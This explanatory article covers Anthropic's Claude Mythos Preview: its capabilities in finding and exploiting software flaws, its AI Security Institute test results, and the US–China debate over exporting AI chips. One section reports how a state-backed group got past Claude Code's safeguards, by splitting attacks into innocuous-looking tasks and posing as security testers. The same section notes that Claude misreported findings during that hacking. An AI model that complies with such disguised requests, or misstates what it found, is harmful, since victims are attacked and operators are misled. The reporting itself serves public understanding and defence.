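# Claude Mythos Preview in US–China relations and the debate over chip exports

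## Mythos Preview and the chip rules of April 2026

Claude Mythos Preview is a large language model, a system trained mostly on text that can write prose and computer code. The American company Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 but said it would not sell it to the public, largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic instead gave access to about fifty organisations so that they could repair their own systems first. Within months the model was a test case in debates over whether American companies should sell China the chips that such models run on, and whether the United States and China should agree on limits for AI.

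Anthropic chose to withhold the model, although its standing safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require it to. The company was worried about the model's ability to attack software. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanied the announcement, staff began using an early version on 24 February, after a 24-hour safety review that the company had never before thought necessary.

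### Flaws, exploits and patches

A security flaw is a mistake in a program that lets someone make the program do what its makers meant to prevent. An exploit is a working attack that uses the flaw, for instance a sequence of messages that gives the sender control of the machine. A patch is the corrected code, and it protects only computers whose owners install it.

The oldest flaw that Mythos Preview found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain it in Anthropic's technical account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. When one computer sends another a stream of numbered data, the receiver can report which stretches have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. Its code checked where a reported stretch ended but not where it began. An attacker could therefore report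 a beginning some two billion positions away from any real one, far enough for the arithmetic to overflow, and the system would treat that number as both below the gap and above everything received so far. It then deleted the only entry in its list, tried to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crashed. Anyone able to connect to the machine could crash it repeatedly, which is serious for a firewall, but the flaw did not let them take control of it.

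A zero-day is a software flaw that nobody in a position to fix it knows about. An attacker who learns of it first can use it until somebody notices. If the program's maintainers learn of it first, they can write a patch before attackers know about the flaw. For this reason, researchers who find flaws usually wait 90 days before publishing them, or until about 45 days after a patch appears.

Once a patch is published, anyone can compare the old code with the new, find the flaw, and attack systems that have not yet installed the fix. Security researchers call such a flaw an N-day. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and turned more than half of those into working attacks, each of which would previously have taken a skilled person days or weeks. One of the harder ones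 took the model under a day and cost under $2,000.

A few months' head start with a model like this is valuable because the holder can get its own side's software patched before others find the same vulnerabilities, or can quietly collect vulnerabilities in other people's software.

### What the model could do

Anthropic's researchers put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet, gave Mythos Preview a short one-paragraph prompt to find a security flaw, and let it read and run the code. Many copies worked at once, each on a different file, starting with the files the model had ranked most likely to contain flaws. A final copy then checked whether each reported flaw was real and important. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings in addition to the 27-year-old flaw.

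Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Carlini and colleagues estimated that total partly by assuming that the remaining reports would follow the same pattern as 198 that contractors had checked by hand. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of those. Outsiders could not check the total because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, and publishing them would have helped attackers. The researchers instead published cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that they can later use to prove they held particular documents in April.

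The follow-up instalment of Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 22 May, provided better evidence. By then human reviewers, mostly at six outside security firms, had examined 1,752 flaws in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical. Of these, 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% deserved the high or critical rating. At the same rate, the open-source scan alone would yield nearly 3,900 serious flaws, which is consistent with the claim of "thousands". The model's severity ratings look much less reliable than they did in the April sample.

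Earlier models could also find software flaws, but Mythos Preview improved more at exploiting them. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the ability to build complete attacks concerned Anthropic most. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws from a description, Mythos Preview scored 0.83 and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.67. When given flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

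Almost all of the 181 successes relied on the same two bugs, so they do not represent 181 separate ways into Firefox. The test environment also lacked the browser's sandbox, the barrier that normally confines an attack to one part of the program. When the researchers removed the two bugs, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Across both versions of the test, it used four distinct bugs, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and unreliably.

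Results on real systems were also uneven. In the FreeBSD operating system, the model found a 17-year-old flaw in the file-sharing service and wrote an exploit that gives anyone on the internet full control of the server, with no human help after the first request. In Linux, it found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not got past the layered defences from outside. It got past them only from an ordinary account already on the machine, by chaining two to four flaws.

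All of this comes from the company that built the model and hopes eventually to sell others like it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran its own trials. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level "capture the flag" puzzles, which require breaking into a small system and retrieving a hidden string. No model had solved any at that level before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which imitates industrial control equipment.

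A month later the AI Security Institute tested a newer version of the same model, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, as *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10, the same as the first Mythos version. The gap between the two Mythos versions explains the dispute over whether Mythos Preview was anything special. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* points out that some benchmark comparisons used the early version, which was very close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received the much stronger one.

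The institute's test networks had no defenders watching them, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The tests therefore support the claim that Mythos Preview can take over a small, badly protected network once it is inside. They do not show how it would do against a well-guarded one, as the institute itself said explicitly.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic called its restricted-access programme Project Glasswing. Eleven outside organisations joined at the launch: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. All eleven are American, and Nvidia makes the chips at the centre of the export debate. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. According to RTTNews' *Anthropic boosts Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in 15 countries*,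 the first fifty partners included some US government agencies.

Members could use the model only for security work, such as searching their own code and the open-source code they depend on, or testing their networks by attacking them. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, members would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million of output. Automatic classifiers checked for misuse, such as building a computer worm, but did not block anything, because a defender testing a system has to do much of what an attacker does. Anthropic planned to block the worst requests to models on general sale.

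On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, each of which had to meet its security requirements before joining. Power, water, healthcare and communications were better represented than among the first partners, who had by then found more than ten thousand serious flaws, many more than had been patched. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said the company expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

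In its April announcement, Anthropic cited the model's abilities as another reason why the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". That position is contested, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in it. One proposed way to keep the lead is to limit the chips that China can buy.

### Compute and how chips are made

Compute is the processing power needed to train and run an AI model. Training builds the model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, which takes many thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model, and it requires more compute with every additional user and task. Inference matters a great deal for hacking. The AI Security Institute allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on its simulated networks and found that Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. A country's stock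 of chips therefore affects whether it can build such a model, how many copies it can run, and for how long.

Most advanced AI runs on graphics processors, chips that do a very large number of simple calculations at once. Nvidia designs the leading ones and releases a new generation every couple of years. The A100 belongs to the Ampere generation, and the H100 and H200 belong to the next one, Hopper. Blackwell came after Hopper.

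TSMC manufactures Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. Chip factories label their production methods, or process nodes, in nanometres. Labels such as "7nm" and "3nm" no longer measure any part of a chip, but a smaller number means a newer method, which fits more transistors into the same area and lets the chip do more calculation with the same electricity. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints circuits onto silicon with light of very short wavelength. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines. A factory without them can reach about 7nm by printing the same layer several times with older deep ultraviolet equipment, but this is slower and spoils more chips.

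High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor, so that data arrives fast enough to keep the processor busy. Some experts regard it as the main obstacle to China's own AI chips, including Huawei's Ascend series, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

### Chip controls from 2022 to April 2026

Before 2022, the United States mostly restricted individual Chinese companies, especially Huawei. On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, began restricting chip technology for all of China. The bureau justified this by citing the use of advanced chips in weapons of mass destruction, military modernisation and human rights abuses (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). The rule added advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, to the list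 of goods that need an export licence. It also added licence requirements for items going to Chinese supercomputers and chip factories, and covered some chips made outside the United States.

Nvidia could no longer sell the A100 and H100 to China, so it made versions for that market. The A800 and H800 had a slower link between chips, 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600, which put them just under the threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. In 2023 the bureau closed that gap by judging chips on their total processing performance and their performance per unit of area. Nvidia then made the H20, a cut-down H100 with fewer processing cores. It kept the H100's fast memory, which made it better for inference than its modest speed suggests. In 2024 the bureau added controls on high-bandwidth memory and more factory equipment. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden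 administration tried to limit chip exports to most of the world, to stop China from getting chips through other countries, but the Trump administration scrapped that rule.

The US then blocked sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and decided three months later to lift the block, according to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. In August the bureau approved sales on condition that the US government receive 15% of the proceeds. By then, Beijing was raising security concerns about the chip.

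On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a far stronger chip, for a 25% cut. Until then applications to export it had faced a "presumption of denial", in practice a ban. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the new policy into effect on 15 January 2026 and was the rule in force when Mythos Preview appeared.

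Under the rule, officials judge an application case by case if the chip's total processing performance is under 21,000 and its memory moves less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. Total processing performance is the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, for a total of roughly 15,800. Blackwell's main data-centre chips exceed 21,000.

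The seller has further conditions to meet:

- Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States, and may not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers and keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely, and the seller must list remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

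Chinese companies' data centres in most other countries got no such opening. There the presumption of denial stayed.

The laboratory test also gave the government a way to collect its 25%. Chips made in Taiwan have to enter the United States for testing, and the government charges the 25% as an import tariff when they do. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) cast doubt on whether this was lawful, since a statute forbids fees in connection with export licences and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. It also suggested that few people were likely to sue, since chipmakers could lose their licences if they won.

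Nvidia could sell the H200 to China under licence, but on 24 February, six weeks before Anthropic's announcement, a Commerce Department official told Congress that it had sold none there, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). American caution was only part of the reason. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* describes the Chinese government urging companies to avoid American chips unless they had no alternative.

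### Main events after the announcement, 2026

- 7 April: Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing.
- By 14 April: the AI Security Institute publishes its first test results.
- May: Washington licenses H200 sales to Chinese buyers.
- 13 May: the AI Security Institute publishes results for the newer, stronger version.
- 22 May: Anthropic reports more than ten thousand serious flaws found under Glasswing.
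- 2 June: Anthropic extends Glasswing to about 150 more organisations.
- 12 June: the Commerce Department uses export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Access returns on 1 July, according to Lawfare (October 2026), in "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System".
- 6 October: Anthropic moves Glasswing's members into a wider programme with three levels of access, open to security professionals who apply.

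## The case for keeping chips from China

On 15 April 2026, eight days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *Jensen Huang*, an interview with the chief executive of Nvidia. The two argued about China for nearly forty minutes. Huang wanted to sell chips there, which would earn his company money, and Patel argued against selling them. Patel said that he did not know whether selling chips to China was good, and that he liked to play devil's advocate against his guests. In an earlier interview, he had asked Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and supports export controls, why America and China could not both have very powerful AI.

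So he was trying out the argument he put to Huang. But other people believe it, and some of them have worked on chip policy for years.

### The argument in steps

Patel made his case in pieces, between Huang's replies. In order, the steps are:

1. Compute is an input to training, so a lab with more of it can train a better model.
2. Compute is also an input to inference, so a country with more of it can run more copies. A million AI hackers are more dangerous than a thousand.
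3. American labs reached the level of Mythos Preview first partly because they had more compute.
4. Whoever gets there first has time to patch their software before the other side can attack it.
5. Every additional chip sold to China therefore has a security cost.

Huang thought that this only worked at the extremes. For the Americans to be safe, he said, China would have to have no compute at all, and it already had more than enough to build a model like Mythos Preview. Patel, who had already granted that China could eventually train such a model, replied that "any marginal compute is helpful", so he was not relying on a threshold. On his argument, a country is more dangerous if it can run two thousand copies of the model instead of one thousand, or if its labs can train it in one year instead of two.

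In the AI Security Institute's tests, Mythos Preview took over a simulated network in about three in ten attempts. If it did as well against real networks, enough compute for ten attempts would yield about three takeovers, and enough for twenty would yield about six. Each extra chip probably adds less when many copies of the model search the same program, since they will keep finding the same flaws, but there is a lot of other software to search.

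Huang also pointed out that China has half of the world's AI researchers, which he took as a sign that denying it chips would not hold it back. Patel drew the opposite conclusion, because good researchers get more done with more compute and the leaders of Chinese labs had said that compute was what they lacked.

Huang agreed that the United States should be first and have the most compute, and that it would be bad if Chinese companies were first to find the flaws in American software. When Patel said that better chips meant more compute for China, Huang answered, "of course we're going to send them compute. So what?" He thought the benefits to American technology were worth it.

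### Amodei and Anthropic

Amodei opposed chip sales to China long before Mythos Preview. He told ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter on China and technology, that he wrote an essay on export controls because of the public reaction to DeepSeek. He saw the cheap Chinese model as part of a steady fall in costs, while people who had not followed the field thought it changed everything. In January 2026, as the Trump administration opened the way for H200 sales, he said shipping them would be "a big mistake" and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026).

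In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that Mythos Preview proved "beyond doubt" that AI models now matter to national strategy. He thinks a country three years behind in AI might be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips and chipmaking machines among its members and denies them to adversaries. Other countries could join if they met the coalition's standards.

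Anthropic had set out its own case on 14 May in *2028* (2026), a policy paper with one scenario in which America keeps a large lead and one in which China draws level. The paper adds several points to Patel's argument, including a reply to people who say that a shortage of chips forces Chinese labs to invent more efficient methods. Researchers find such methods by running experiments, which also take compute, so the labs with the most chips should find the most improvements. Anthropic expects this effect to grow as AI models do more of the research.

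Anthropic also estimated in the paper that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones, and thought that tighter controls could extend the lead to between 12 and 24 months. China would then have to wait until 2029 or 2030 for the equivalent of an American model released in 2028. Patel's argument depends on a much weaker claim, that some extra time is better than none.

Anthropic also worries that a close race would lead companies to release models before testing them properly and make governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. The paper says that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It also cites an American government test that used a common jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safety training. A DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.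 These figures support the claim that Chinese labs take fewer precautions, but they don't show that a larger American lead would make anyone more careful.

Anthropic wants the government to stop chip smuggling, block Chinese companies from using American chips in foreign data centres, and tighten the limits on chipmaking machines. It has a commercial interest in these policies because its models compete with cheaper Chinese ones. It doesn't sell chips, so it doesn't lose revenue when Nvidia loses a customer. Huang complained to Patel that the policy sacrificed one layer of the AI industry for another, "all for the benefit of one company".

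### Buchanan on what China would do

Ben Buchanan was a senior adviser on AI in the Biden White House and now advises Anthropic, as the host disclosed in ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*. He said that Mythos Preview appeared to have "a huge compute requirement", so export controls would limit who could have anything like it for a while, though he did not know how long. Huang told Patel that Anthropic had trained the model on a "fairly mundane" amount of fairly mundane hardware. The two claims conflict, and neither man gave a figure. Each has ties to a company that would benefit if people believed him.

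Buchanan thought that if only one state had a model like Claude Mythos Preview, it would probably keep the model secret. In his view, that state would find flaws nobody else knew of, break into other countries' systems and stay there to collect information and prepare for later operations. He expected that China would have used the model for espionage rather than giving it to defenders first, as Anthropic did.

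Michael Sulmeyer, a former assistant secretary of defence for cyber policy, said on the same programme that when only the attacker knows about a flaw, "it's pretty open season".

### Support in Congress

Politicians who oppose the sales mostly give broader reasons. The day after Trump announced the H200 decision, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer warned in *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Donald Trump’s Reckless Decision* that it would strengthen China's armed forces and help China in the AI race. In *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks Warning President Trump To Protect America’s Economic Interests*, delivered during Trump's trip to China in May 2026, he called it "dangerous" to sell AI chips to Chinese companies linked with the military. He did not mention Mythos Preview or hacking, and was at least as concerned about which country's AI would shape the world economy.

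Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee on 11 June that Mythos had underscored both the risks and the opportunities of advanced AI in areas like cyber. He said recent news of smuggling and loopholes suggested that vast quantities of the best American AI technology had already reached China, and he asked for stronger rules and tighter enforcement.

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, had proposed a milder policy in August 2025. According to the committee's *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI*, he wanted to let China buy chips slightly better than the best it could mass-produce itself, while holding its total AI compute to 10% of America's. By Patel's reasoning, every chip sold does some harm, even below the 10% limit. Moolenaar was willing to accept some of that harm to keep Chinese buyers dependent on American products.

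Another Republican proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would give Congress a say in individual sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* compares the bill to the power Congress has had since 1976 to review foreign arms sales. The Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reports that by July 2026 senators were preparing to add it to the annual defence bill, along with the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. The three bills have support from both parties and cover AI chips and the equipment for making them. Amodei has endorsed the first two.

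The push grew stronger in November, after press reports alleged that Huang had had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent. Lawmakers and campaigners quoted in The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026) thought the news made new chip laws more likely. *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reported demands to investigate Nvidia and oversee the Commerce Department's export policy. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reported that by the end of the month Huang was back as chief executive, Trump was vouching for him, and members of both parties still wanted tighter limits. The allegations may change votes, but they do not show whether selling chips to China makes American software less safe.

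### Evidence of intent

Patel's five steps leave out a premise that the conclusion needs, which is that someone in China would use the chips to attack American software. The most direct evidence on this is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which describes hackers using an earlier Claude model.

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group got into a handful of them.

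The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. They built a system that divided each attack into small jobs that looked harmless on their own. They also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Copies of Claude then mapped networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. People picked the targets and approved the important steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work.

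While hacking, Claude reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it found them, and notified the victims and the authorities.

The campaign is good evidence that hackers working for China will use a capable model when they can get one, although Anthropic did not publish its grounds for blaming the Chinese state and was already advocating export controls. A complete ban on chip sales would not have stopped the hackers, because they used an American model through accounts with an American company. Anthropic could close those accounts because it ran the model. The episode does help the case for controls, since nobody in America could cut off hackers using a model that runs in a Chinese data centre.

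It is also less clear that the Chinese state could use any model a Chinese company built. Anthropic's 2028 paper says that if a Chinese lab had reached the level of Mythos Preview first, the Communist Party would have had first access. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, sees some validity in this claim, since Chinese regulations on software flaws might require a lab to tell the government first. But the regulations are vague about who has to report and which flaws count, and Chinese researchers still help disclose flaws. Ding also doubts that AI will help attackers more than defenders.

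### Which premises can be checked

The first four steps are claims of fact. Few people dispute the first, that compute helps in training, although Huang thinks most progress has come from better algorithms. The AI Security Institute's trials support part of the second, since Mythos Preview got further when it could use more tokens. More inference compute therefore improves a single attack, as well as allowing more attacks.

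Checking the third step would require knowing how much compute Mythos Preview took and how much Chinese labs had. Even with both numbers, it would be hard to say how much of the American lead came from chips. American labs also have far more revenue and investment, according to Anthropic's own paper.

The fourth step depends on how long the lead lasts and how people use it. Glasswing's partners soon knew of far more flaws than they had patches for, a kind of problem Buchanan and Sulmeyer had expected. Some old programs have no maintainers left to write a patch, and critical infrastructure operators may run their systems for months or years without stopping to install one. A few months' head start therefore helps a power company much less than it helps a browser maker.

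### Objections to the conclusion

Someone could accept all four premises and still want to sell the chips. Huang said Patel's logic would equally justify refusing to sell China microprocessors, ordinary memory chips (DRAM) or electricity, since AI needs those too. Patel replied that the United States already controls the technology for making the most advanced DRAM. Huang answered that American companies sell China a lot of memory and processors, and that he thought this was right.

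Both were correct about the facts. Washington restricts some of these goods, such as high-bandwidth memory, and allows others. Huang's objection still weakens Patel's argument somewhat. By Patel's reasoning, selling nearly anything useful to an AI lab does some harm to security, so a government cannot decide what to ban just by showing that a sale does harm. It has to know how large the harm is and what it would give up by refusing the sale. Huang made the same point about benefits when he asked Patel to admit that any marginal sale helps American industry. An H200 does much more for a large AI model than a desktop processor does, which is a good reason to treat them differently, but that reason depends on the size of the effect, which the marginal argument does not take into account.

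Another problem is that selling China a chip may not increase its total compute. Patel said that Huawei's chip had between a third and a half of the H200's performance, and Huang answered that the Chinese use twice as many. If a buyer who cannot get an H200 does the same work with two Huawei chips, the ban only gives Huawei a customer. If Huawei has already sold every chip it can make, an H200 adds all of its compute to China's total. Huang argued both that Chinese companies could manage without Nvidia and that they wanted its chips because they were better. He saw no contradiction, since companies that cannot get the better chip use the one they can get.

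Huang's point about energy supports Patel's case. Huang said that China had so much electricity that fully powered data centres were standing empty. If so, China lacks the chips to fill them, and Nvidia's chips would fill empty space instead of replacing Huawei's. Huang replied that China could fill the space itself with larger numbers of older chips, but that depends on how many it can make.

Controls might also reduce China's compute now but increase it later, by giving Chinese companies a reason to build a chip industry beyond the reach of American rules. Ding thinks this risk matters more if AI takes a decade or longer to change the balance of power. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, acknowledges that a model like Mythos in hostile hands could seem to justify controls, but calls it a fallacy that denying technology to rivals keeps the United States ahead. Brookings'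 *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* also argues that badly designed controls have often backfired. It draws on an article by Tal Feldman and Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, who wrote that much of the decision depends on whether superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is close. Sullivan, however, called the loosening of controls "nuts".

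Ding expects the change to be slow, because the more than ten technologies with many uses that he has studied took a long time to spread. Electricity changed armies over decades, mostly through communications, transport and supply. This is a fair reply to Anthropic's claim that a government could field new military abilities within weeks. It works less well for hacking, because a model that writes exploits can be used at once, without new factories or retrained soldiers. With Mythos Preview, the slow part has been the defenders' patching.

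The argument about Mythos Preview concerns the months between the day when attackers could have such a model and the day when defenders have finished patching, so it does not depend on superintelligence being close. It holds only until China has a comparable model. After that, withholding chips can still limit the number of copies but can no longer delay the first one. Supporters of lasting controls therefore have to argue, as Anthropic does, that each new model will be dangerous too.

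Finally, Ding thinks tighter chip controls will make China less willing to cooperate on safety, especially if the two countries ever want to verify an agreement using features built into the chips. He accepts that the controls might be worthwhile anyway, but wants their supporters to acknowledge this drawback. Anthropic believes talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead.

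## The case for selling chips to China

Huang expects Chinese companies to build powerful AI with or without American chips, and he would rather they built it on Nvidia's. In the interview with Patel, he argued that this was good for the United States as well as for his company. Mythos Preview made that argument harder to defend, because Patel could name something specific that extra chips might help China do.

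### Huang's argument

Huang argues that refusing to sell chips to China does very little for safety, because China can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. He said that China made 60% of the world's mainstream chips, that 7nm chips were "essentially Hopper", and that labs had trained most of today's models on Hopper. If such chips are enough to train a model like Mythos Preview, Nvidia loses its Chinese customers while the controls barely delay the danger.

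The 60% figure does little to support Huang's case. Alec Stapp, co-founder of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, objected that it measures the number of chips rather than how many calculations they can do, which is what matters for AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and owns Nvidia shares, collected this and many other reactions in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*. He thinks Huang is wrong about nearly all of this.

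The rest of Huang's case is about industry. He describes AI as a five-layer cake, with energy at the bottom, followed by chips, infrastructure, models and applications. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), from the month before Anthropic's announcement, he called it a terrible mistake to tie the American layers together, because then no layer could do better than the most restricted one. He wants American companies to compete for customers at each layer separately. He thinks applications matter most because he expects the countries that use AI most to gain most from it.

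Nvidia's strength in the chip layer depends heavily on CUDA, the software that programmers use to run calculations on its processors. Nvidia launched CUDA twenty years ago, and several hundred million of its chips are now in use. A programmer who writes for CUDA can find those chips in every large cloud service and can build on tools that other programmers have written. As more programmers use CUDA, they write more tools, which attract more buyers. Huang says that half of the world's AI developers are in China. While they work with CUDA, they improve it for its other users, and if they cannot buy Nvidia's chips, they will do the same for Huawei. He was already making this argument in October 2025, when Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero, as Fortune (2025) reported.

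Chinese labs also publish more open models, which anyone can download and run, than labs in any other country. Huang said developers currently build them on Nvidia's chips, and he fears they will start tuning them for Huawei's. A company in the Middle East or Southeast Asia that downloaded a free Chinese model would then find it worked best on Chinese hardware, and might buy the hardware too. For this reason he said it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei's chips first. He also thinks security depends on open models. He expects thousands of AI agents to watch over each powerful agent, and the people building them need open models, many of which come from China.

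Huang cited telecommunications as a precedent. He told Patel that policies like the ones Patel was defending had driven the American industry out of most of the world, to the point where the United States no longer controlled its own telecommunications. He didn't say which policies he meant. The example is a fair warning that a country can lose an industry and regret it, but it is little evidence against export controls unless they caused the loss. Mowshowitz rejects both Huang's account of the history and the comparison with chips.

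### What Huang conceded

Huang agreed that the United States should come first, and he does not want to sell China everything. "Nobody's advocating all or nothing," he told Patel. American labs hear about Nvidia's new chips first and get the first chance to buy them. If they lack the money, Nvidia sometimes invests in them. Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, was for the United States. In October, Huang still said that American companies should get "the best, the soonest and the most" (Nusca, 2026, *What Nvidia's CEO told Fortune about China*).

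He also accepted that Nvidia might lose in China. What he objected to was giving up the market without competing for it.

Huang also made a less noticeable concession that matters more for Mythos Preview. When Patel asked how building on American technology would stop Chinese companies from launching attacks if their models were good enough, Huang answered that there was "no guarantee either way". So even if the industrial arguments all hold, they do not show that selling chips to China would make anyone safer from hacking. On safety, Huang offers only his claim that China already has enough compute and his hope for talks between the two countries.

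The concessions are also hard to reconcile with that claim. If compute stopped mattering once a country had enough to build a model like Mythos, the United States would have no reason to want far more of it than China, yet Huang wants "mountains" of it.

### How better chips could make no difference

Huang said that Nvidia's chips were much better than Huawei's, and also that China would do the same things without them. He saw no contradiction between these claims, reasoning that buyers take the best chip they can get.

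That is a good explanation of what buyers do. A Chinese lab can prefer Nvidia and still manage with Huawei, so the two statements do not contradict each other. But Patel was asking what the lab gains when it gets the chip it prefers. When he said that better meant more compute, Huang disagreed and said Nvidia's chips were better because they were easier to program and had a better ecosystem. Those advantages also increase what the lab can do, because engineers who spend less time fighting with the software can train more models. Huang soon returned to the benefits for America.

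The economist Noah Smith (2026), in *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate*, also asks why AI companies pay Nvidia enough for it to earn up to $120 billion a year in profit if a lab could do just as well by wiring together cheap old chips.

Huang has a partial answer to this, though he gave it in reply to something else. American data centres are short of power, so they pay extra for chips that do more work per watt, and by Nvidia's figures Blackwell is up to fifty times as efficient as Hopper. Where power is almost free, he said, nobody needs to care about efficiency. This would explain American prices. It would also give Chinese labs much less reason to pay for Nvidia's chips, leaving only its software to keep Chinese developers loyal.

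Both of Huang's statements can be true if they refer to different amounts of compute. China might have enough to build one model of this kind without Nvidia's chips, but the chips might let it build the model sooner or run many more copies. In that case, selling the chips does have the downside that Patel repeatedly asked Huang to acknowledge. Huang kept changing the subject, as Kantrowitz (2026) noticed in *Jensen's Puzzling Logic*.

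Peter Wildeford, another critic Mowshowitz quotes, alleged a second contradiction. He argued that Huang cannot say both that controls failed because China innovated anyway and that China will leave the American ecosystem unless it gets chips. This objection seems weaker than the first, because Chinese labs could innovate in either case and still choose their hardware based on what they can buy.

### Lock-in: cars, phones and processors

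Huang's case for selling chips to China depends on strong lock-in, meaning that developers find it hard to switch from the chips and software they already use. If lock-in is weak, selling to China now brings no lasting advantage.

Patel doubted that it was. Tesla sold excellent electric cars in China for years and Apple sold excellent phones, but Chinese companies came to dominate both markets anyway. Huang answered that Nvidia was "not a car". Drivers can easily switch brands, but moving to a new computing platform takes a lot of time and effort. He cited x86 and Arm, two families of processor design whose users have stayed with them for decades. He had told Stratechery that many businesses still depend on software written for x86 and do not want to move it.

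This answers the Tesla example, but Huang never addressed the iPhone. The iPhone has its own operating system and a large body of apps written for it, which is the kind of ecosystem he was describing, yet Chinese phone makers grew large alongside it. His own examples are also mixed, since x86 kept its customers but Arm still became a major platform.

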